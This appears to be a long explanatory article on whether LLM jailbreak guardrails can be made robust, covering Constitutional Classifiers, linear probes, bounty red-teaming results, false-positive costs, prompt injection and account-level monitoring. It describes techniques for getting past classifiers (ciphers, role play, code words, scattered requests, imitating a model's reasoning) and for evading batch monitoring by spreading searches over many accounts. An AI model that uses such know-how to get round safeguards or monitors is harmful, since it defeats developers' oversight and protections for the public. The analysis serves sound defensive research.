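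Wei and colleagues' other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand language from an enormous amount of text, including verse, computer code and many languages, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It therefore understands requests in some forms that it has not learned to refuse. Poetry seems to be one such form, since a poem can keep a request's meaning while looking nothing like the refusal examples.

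Style can affect a model more than a human reader would expect. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, discusses experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks that imitate the style of a model's internal reasoning. The model can mistake such text for its own reasoning and act on it. When the researchers removed that style but kept the meaning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They conclude that defending against injected text will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to tell their own text from other people's.

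Attackers can also combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesises that a model may resist several techniques one at a time and still fail when an attacker uses them together, because the combination lies outside what refusal training covered. Twenty techniques can be combined in more than a million ways, even ignoring their order, so a developer cannot train against every combination and has to rely on the model to generalise from the ones it has seen.

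Davies used a red-teaming competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan AI to check whether more capable models generalise their refusals better. Models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were somewhat harder to jailbreak, but the difference was small compared with the gain from about 10 minutes to seven hours. He attributes the larger gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional robustness training.

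Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation fit many known jailbreaks, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a hypothesis and says the causes of failure are insufficiently understood. Neither explanation implies that the gaps are permanent. More varied refusal examples should close some of them, and researchers have to measure how hard the rest are to find.

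### Harmful and harmless requests overlap

Guardrails would be hard to enforce in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses, even if every request were interpreted perfectly. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses. The Spokesman-Review reports that the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by describing the work as a penetration test. LayerX told Anthropic about the loophole, but it was still open weeks later. Closing it might stop some criminals but also keep companies from testing their own defences.

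Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request, and 990 of them want to protect a network while 10 want to break into one. A guardrail that uses only the request gives them all the same score, so it must either block the 990 harmless users or help the 10 attackers. Neither a different threshold nor better training can separate the two groups. To do that, the developer needs other information, such as who the user is.

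Without that information, developers have to choose which errors they prefer. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and does not try to block them all. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers is then likely to obtain something harmless.

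The margin also affects ordinary users. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the service switched him to a less capable model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). After later improvements, Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model and concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

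People can also disagree about whether a guardrail should block a particular response at all. In the case that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Amazon researchers asked the model to repair faulty code, and it identified security flaws that it would not list when asked directly. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report on the case, considered this normal defensive work. Willison quotes her as arguing that the ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". On her account, the guardrail had not failed, because the model should give that response.

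The overlap between legitimate and harmful requests is smaller for some subjects. Many programmers need to find security flaws, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need for complete instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer can block requests for such instructions with few false positives, so the overlap is a much weaker argument against guardrails on that subject. In fields where the overlap is large, it limits how precisely a guardrail can enforce a rule, even when nobody is searching for adversarial token sequences.

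### A decade of broken defences for image classifiers

Security researchers also base this view on experience with adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, broke many of the early defences for image classifiers. One of them, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the first network's output probabilities, which made the gradients that attackers relied on much less useful. In 2016, Carlini and David Wagner introduced an attack that defeated this defence and most others of the time. In 2018, he and his colleagues broke seven of nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

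Many of the defences that failed in 2018 made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Some added a processing step with no usable gradient, which stalled standard attacks and made the classifier look robust. The attackers replaced that step with a similar one whose gradient they could compute, and their attacks worked again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note that in other areas of machine-learning security, researchers have repeatedly broken defences against poisoned training data and recovered knowledge that developers had tried to make models "unlearn". The group also broke 12 recent defences for language models. After so many failures, it is reasonable to doubt a new defence until capable attackers have tried hard to defeat it and failed.

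But the record for image classifiers is an imperfect guide to commercial chatbots. Researchers attacking image classifiers usually had the model's weights, which users of a closed chatbot lack, and gradient attacks are less reliable on text. On the other hand, attackers can change a prompt more freely than an image. Nasr and colleagues also think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years ago, because most developers reuse old attack prompts or run generic algorithms without adapting them.

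Carlini and his colleagues criticise weak evidence for robustness, but they do not claim that strong defences are impossible. They argue that a defence is not robust if it fails against any adaptive attack, meaning one designed and tuned against that particular defence. Their work is therefore good evidence against trusting an untested guardrail, but much weaker evidence that no guardrail could ever succeed.

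### How far the public statements go

Some of the clearest denials of perfect robustness come from AI companies. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on 12 June 2026 and its post about restoring the model on 30 June. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) discusses attacks on its web-browsing assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes a broader statement OpenAI made about its safeguards when it previewed GPT-5.6. The table sorts these claims, and those of Fredrikson and Davies, by the kind of robustness they concern.

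| Source | Claim | Kind of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Perfect jailbreak resistance is probably not possible for any company at present | Strict |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2026 | Making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible | Strict, with no time limit |
| Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually | Within a budget, if the budget is large |
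| OpenAI, December 2025 | Prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved | Strict, for prompt injection only |
| OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it | No single safeguard is enough against determined misuse | Within a budget, for one layer alone |
| Fredrikson | Determined people can bypass guardrails, sometimes easily | Within a budget, sometimes a small one |
| Davies | His team jailbroke every model it tested | Within a budget of expert hours |

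People often cite OpenAI's sentence about prompt injection in arguments about jailbreaks. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, for example, uses it to support the claim that all AI models can be hacked. The two problems are closely related, but OpenAI was writing only about prompt injection. Its claims about jailbreaks are more limited. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though a more robust model can still fail often.

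Anthropic had a reason to emphasise that perfect enforcement is impossible, because it was contesting a government order that followed a reported jailbreak. But Davies, who works for a government institute, also doubts that developers will soon stop determined attackers.

These statements are all consistent with guardrails being economically robust, but there is evidence against that for particular models. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 to obtain harmful responses from six models. Their misinformation prompts succeeded every time against chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models worked. Some prohibited responses were therefore cheap to obtain, but developers have concentrated their defences on areas other than misinformation. Davies says that jailbreaking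 one model took about five hours for prohibited biology requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories.

### The comparison with ordinary software

The main reply to the case against perfect enforcement is that ordinary software always has flaws too, and people still find it worth securing. Banks run software that certainly contains undiscovered bugs, and they limit the damage by looking for flaws before criminals do, fixing them quickly and watching for break-ins. The Decoder applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that the severity of a jailbreak and the speed of the response matter more than whether one exists.

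Anthropic and OpenAI both accept the reply and run their defences accordingly. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or require a lot of resources to find. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Like attackers, developers can search persistently, and they can block the jailbreaks they find before an attacker uses them.

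But language models are harder to repair than most software. Anthropic itself compares the two, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them. Programmers can also prevent the whole class of SQL injection attacks by sending commands and user input to the database separately, which current language models do not allow.

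After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the reported technique and says that it now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A failure rate of up to 1% may be acceptable when the response that gets through is minor, as Anthropic says it was here, but it would be a poor result for a flaw that gave an attacker something dangerous. Willison made this point about prompt injection in 2025, writing that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade." At the time, Anthropic's safeguards were stopping 89% of test attacks on Claude Opus 4.

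## The view that guardrails can be made strong enough

Whether blocking 99% of attacks is good enough depends on how hard the remaining 1% are to find and what an attacker can do with them. Researchers who think developers can make guardrails strong enough usually concede that some inputs will always get through. They want those inputs to be so hard to find, and so limited in use, that few attackers would succeed or even try.

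Sharma and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of a dangerous process in which the attacker needs help with each of N steps. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is then 0.6ᴺ, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. On these assumptions, a guardrail that fails on most single questions still prevents most attempts at a long process.

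The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can use it at every step, which removes the protection that independence provides.

The value of a jailbreak also depends on what else the attacker could use. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. In one of its examples, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have received a high rating in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

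### From written rules to trained classifiers

Most of the evidence for this view comes from Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of input and output classifiers. The constitution is the list of permitted and restricted topics behind their training examples. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, and restricts recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

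1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has received descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques writes new attacks, including some that are very long or take several turns.
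4. Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results, together with a large collection of ordinary harmless requests.

The rewriting in step 2 is meant to address mismatched generalisation, because a classifier trained on the same restricted content in many languages and styles should recognise it in more of them. To restrict something new, Anthropic edits the constitution and repeats the process.

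The output classifier has the harder task because it has to predict from the first part of a response whether the whole will be harmful. In training, Sharma and colleagues first used each token's own score, then gradually switched to the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the software uses the classifier, since one high enough score ends the response regardless of any later scores.

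To see how much each layer contributed, the researchers tested a random 10% of the attack prompts from their first bounty programme. A model without refusal training gave a prohibited response to about 16% of them, and a model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were probably low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than refusal training did.

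### Two human tests of the first generation

For the bounty programme, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single technique that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the system to them and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but none contained answers to all ten.

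The prototype that withstood this effort also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but those attacks were static, and the thousands of hours of human red-teaming had tested the prototype instead.

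In February 2025, Anthropic put Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with guardrails for a week and invited the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the last answer. Successful techniques included ciphers, role play and innocent code words for chemicals.

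The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants almost at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to see whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. These differences make the result less alarming, but a few hundred people still found a universal jailbreak in less than 4,000 hours of combined work.

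### Judging the response together with the request

Attackers got around the two-classifier design by using code words. Some also scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text for the model to assemble, so the input classifier did not recognise the request.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced to counter the code words also helps against scattered requests. It checks the request first, then each new batch of the response, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to put it together. The researchers needed no new training method because their ordinary input classifiers already worked well in this role. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every response increased the guardrail's computation by 50%.

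They reduced the computation required by using a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at this stage wastes some computation but does not block the user, so the developer can set a low threshold. About 10% of traffic reached the main classifier. If running the main classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, and the first stage uses more than three-quarters of that.

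### A probe on the model's own activity

Using a linear probe as the first stage makes that stage almost free. After t tokens, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

p(harmful | x₁ … xₜ) = σ(w · ψₜ + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψₜ is the list of the main model's activations at token t, from all its layers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sum z = w · ψₜ + b can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability: z = −4 becomes 2%, and z = 2 becomes 88%. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

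A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the researchers average z over the latest 16 tokens. If fifteen of them score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, a probability below 4%. The odd token alone would have produced a probability above 99.9%. When the system is in use, it smooths the scores with a running average, which needs less memory.

The labels in the training data cause another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses both begin by beating butter with sugar, but one becomes the prohibited lemon cake and the other a vanilla cake. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the butter, since the same line appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the error at each token by a weight

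αₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can give the butter a low score without much penalty and raise its estimate when the lemons appear. If it raises a confident alarm during the vanilla recipe, that token gets a large weight and training corrects it.

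On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as the main classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's errors overlapped less with the main classifier's errors than a second, smaller classifier's did, so combining the probe with the main classifier worked better than using either alone. The attacks in this test predated the probe. The researchers also chose the combination's weights on the test data, but this is a minor problem because equal weights did nearly as well.

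In the final system, the probe covers every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The software then adds the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

An attack on an escalated exchange must therefore keep the summed score low, and that score depends on both a separate model's evaluation of the text and the main model's internal activity.

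### The red-teaming record of the second generation

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that bounty participants found. They define a high-risk vulnerability as a technique that gets a model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A technique that does this for all eight counts here as universal.

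| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. That is less than half the older rate, and it is somewhat firmer evidence that reading the request and the response together helps.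 The data cannot show that the final system is more robust than the cascade. The tests are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the second and third tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks of the older design. A determined person could therefore still make substantial progress against the final system in less than a working week, but nobody in the programme got it to answer all eight questions.

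The paper acknowledges in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage cascade with universal jailbreaks. The bounty result therefore overstated the cascade's robustness, and the paper reports no comparable attempt by outside experts to break the final system.

### The price in false positives

A guardrail also has to let ordinary users work. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything, and recorded what it would have blocked. It would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system and 44% for the 2025 prototype.

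The redesign probably accounts for less than half of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase measured in a small sample, with a different model and different rules. In the table's like-for-like comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third.

Neither figure separates false positives from correctly blocked attacks. If, for illustration, one exchange in 100,000 were a real attack, ten million exchanges would include 100 attacks. Even if the final system caught all of them, 4,900 of its 5,000 refusals would be false positives. An average rate also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than a poet.

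Some false positives are deliberate, because the classifier also blocks harmless requests close to the prohibited ones as a safety margin. If the lemon cake recipe is prohibited, the margin might include recipes for orange cake and lemon biscuits. An attacker who lowers the classifier's score a little gets a biscuit recipe, and has to lower it much further to get the cake recipe. Anthropic says that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 were minor ones of this kind. The margin doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak, which gets past the classifier even for requests well inside the prohibited area.

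Fable 5 shows how much legitimate use a large margin can block. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said the guardrails switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, including correct blocks. A session can contain many exchanges, so this rate is not comparable with the 0.05%. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

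Switching to a weaker model makes each false positive less costly, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic has also reduced their number several times, by its own measurements:

- In August 2026, it rewrote the biology section of the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer switches on biology questions.
- In September, Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of this to a change in policy, as users may now ask the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them.
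- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. The company says that the safeguards are as robust as before.

The August and September changes reduced false positives in different ways. Better rules and training can help a classifier separate harmless requests from harmful ones, which reduces false positives without making attacks easier. Permitting more kinds of request also reduces them, but only by narrowing what the guardrail has to block. The only support for the claim that robustness stayed the same in November is Anthropic's own statement.

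### Refusals that improve with more reasoning

Developers can also have the main model do more computation before it responds. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, which gives them a chance to work out what an unusual prompt means and compare it with their rules. This could help with mismatched generalisation, since a request in verse should be easier to recognise once the model has restated it in plain prose.

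In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They ran several kinds of attack while letting the models reason for longer. In many cases, the share of attempts that succeeded fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, although the researchers had not trained them against those attacks. Important exceptions included prohibited requests that an attacker could word so that the rules arguably allowed an answer, because more reasoning does not settle what an ambiguous rule means.

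Long reasoning on every request would be slow and use a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues mention TARS, a 2025 method by Taeyoun Kim and colleagues that varies the amount of reasoning with the complexity of the request. Like the classifier cascade, it spends most of its computation on requests where using less would be risky.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. The suffixes in *Claudini* got harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard by making it skip its reasoning, and the attacks Willison discusses worked by imitating a model's reasoning style. A defence that depends on reasoning has to ensure that the reasoning takes place and that the user did not write it.

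### Who ran the tests

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic designed the questions, wrote the marking schemes, paid the participants and decided which techniques counted as universal. Its definitions are public and reasonable, but applying them can involve close judgements. In the 2025 public test, two participants obtained detailed answers to all eight questions with techniques that Anthropic did not count as universal. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

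The grading could also make a guardrail look weaker than it was. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first bounty mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was harmless, and others got very long responses that earned marks through their length. Many of the answers that passed were probably much less useful than their scores suggested.

Participants had limited time and money. Those in the public test spent about 11 hours each, or 3,700 hours in total, while universal jailbreaks of the older design took 27 hours on average in the 2026 comparison, so many people may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one. The later programmes paid at most $35,000, which would not interest an attacker who expected to gain more from the jailbreak itself. The human tests also did not measure what an automated attack could do, and Davies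 and colleagues have since built one that needs only a classifier's flags.

The tests also covered a small part of what guardrails have to do. Participants worked on eight or ten fixed questions about weapons, mainly in chat. A system that protects those answers well may do worse on long programming tasks, where harmful and harmless steps look more alike. The Hacker News reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and outside red teams found none on long tasks either. These results extend the evidence to cybersecurity, but 1,000 hours is about half a year's work for one person.

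Some support comes from outside the companies. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though this is the company's account of their opinion. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours that Davies's team measured is independent evidence that developers can make attacks take longer. Seven hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that bounty participants needed for universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's systems. Differences in the models, the guardrails or the attackers' skill could explain the gap.

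## The view that protection has to come from outside the model

Refusal training and safety classifiers both judge from text whether a request is harmful. Some researchers object that the text is often not enough to tell. They argue that even a guardrail that no token sequence could defeat would still let people do harm, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Developers can consider who a user is and what else they have sent. Email providers and social media companies can defend the services where an attacker would use a model's response.

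### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. A real colleague could send the same email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

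The penetration-testing requests discussed earlier raise a similar difficulty, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that attackers decide how much context the model gets. Someone who wants to spread disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than asking for lies. The essay cites research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. These requests don't need an adversarial suffix, so even strict robustness would not prevent them.

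Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are a problem however they are used. They also accept that a developer may refuse all requests for nude images, because blocking the harmless ones does much less harm than blocking all emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that the choice requires judgement in each case. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say only that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model.

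Weapons are a harder case for their argument. They point out that information on making pathogens is already online, and that the difficult steps, such as growing cells without killing them, mostly raise general questions about synthetic biology. To be sure of not helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 came close to doing that. The later version intervened far less often. If it still blocks the harmful questions, this suggests that a classifier can separate out many of the harmless ones.

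In cybersecurity, Anthropic largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In describing Fable 5's classifiers, it wrote that legitimate and harmful attacks on a network differ in who carries them out and with what authorisation. It therefore blocks high-risk work, such as developing exploits, for all Fable 5 users until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are trustworthy.

### Designing for a model that attackers can fool

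David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reaches a similar conclusion from the way models process text in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a flaw, but he doubts they can ever fully fix it in a language model because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A filter for known attack phrases would not help much because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

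He recommends designing the whole system so that the damage stays tolerable when someone fools the model. Ordinary code, which can't be persuaded, should limit what the model can do. He quotes a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use directly. If the remaining risk is still too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

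He is writing about prompt injection, and limiting a model's tools does little against jailbreaks. But a similar rule for jailbreaks would be to give each user only a model whose worst response the developer could accept that user having. Anthropic followed this rule only in part in June 2026, when it reserved Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners and gave the public Fable 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give an untrusted user much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

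David C's advice on monitoring applies more directly to jailbreaks. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a defender who logs the failed attempts may detect it early.

### Detecting the search

Batch-level monitoring looks for attack patterns across many requests or accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be far easier than judging each request as it arrives. An analyst can review hundreds of queries from one account, take as long as necessary, and use later events, such as a disinformation campaign that contains the model's text, as evidence of intent. Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring as a defense against their own automated attack, which took about 660,000 queries to get past Anthropic's classifiers.

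If the classifier flagged half of those queries, the search would produce 330,000 flags. The same number of ordinary exchanges would produce about 330, at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic measured in December 2025. Even if the classifier flagged only one query in 100, the search would stand out with 6,600 flags. The finished prompt triggers no flags, so a guardrail that judges each exchange separately misses the successful attack.

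Flags can also identify a single account that is running a search. At the 0.05% rate, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests gets 0.5 false flags on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in a billion. In practice, the errors cluster, and if the classifier flagged 5% of a chemistry student's questions, she would collect about 50 flags from 1,000 requests. The developer therefore has to look at the content of the flagged requests as well as their number, because a search program sends thousands of slightly altered copies of the same text, while a student asks many different questions.

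Attackers can make this harder by spreading the search over many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its responses. According to The Hacker News (2026), they got access through resellers who run large networks of such accounts. Someone searching for jailbreaks could also use this kind of service.

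A search of 660,000 queries spread across 24,000 accounts comes to about 28 queries per account. If half of the queries triggered flags, each account would have about 14, which would still look odd. If only one in 100 triggered a flag, about three-quarters of the accounts would have none, and the developer would have to work out that the accounts belonged together. AI News reports that Anthropic traced the three companies' campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used.

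By the time Anthropic published its findings, those accounts had produced about 24 times as many exchanges as the jailbreak search needed. Detection that slow could come too late to stop such a search. But a jailbreak search should be easier to notice than a collection of programming questions, because it triggers safety flags.

An attacker can also search on a private copy of an open model, where no developer is watching, and send only finished prompts to the commercial service. This depends on the prompts transferring to the commercial model, which they did poorly with plain GCG but better with some later algorithms. Prompts that fail to transfer might still trigger flags, but a few dozen flags are much harder to notice than 330,000. The method is probably less useful against a company's own classifier, since attackers may have no similar open model to practise on.

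### Bans and verified access

Monitoring protects a service only if the developer acts on what it finds. If the developer closed each account after ten flags, a search that produced 330,000 flags would use up 33,000 accounts, or 6,600 if the limit were 50 flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used accounts exempt from bans, and that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban.

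Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported in January for the previous six months. Both totals cover violations of all kinds, including use from unsupported regions, and do not show how many users had tried to jailbreak a model, how many opened another account afterwards or how many had done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring works, and totals like these do not answer that complaint.

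A ban does little if the user can easily open a new account, but identity checks make that harder. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had started asking some users for a passport or another government document and a live selfie. An Anthropic spokesperson said this applied to a small number of cases where account activity suggested fraud or abuse.

Developers can also use verification to allow requests they would otherwise block. Trusted organisations use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers would block. Verified access could also separate the defenders from the attackers in the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests, which no classifier could do. Verification would fail if an attacker stole or borrowed a trusted account.

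Verification has to be in place before a developer needs it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

These measures also reduce users' privacy. To find patterns across requests, a company has to keep records of what people asked and link their accounts to each other. An identity check adds a name and a face to those records. Governments can demand the stored data. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for content such as users' prompts, covering eight accounts, and handed over data in both cases. It received another 20 demands for data other than content and complied at least partly with seven. These numbers are small, but they predate the identity checks, and more monitoring would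 leave more data for governments to demand.

### Reporting new attacks

A developer's own monitoring will miss some attacks, and outside researchers can report those if they have somewhere to send them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in September 2025 the NCSC and AISI welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had started. The two bodies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch and make reports easy to reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

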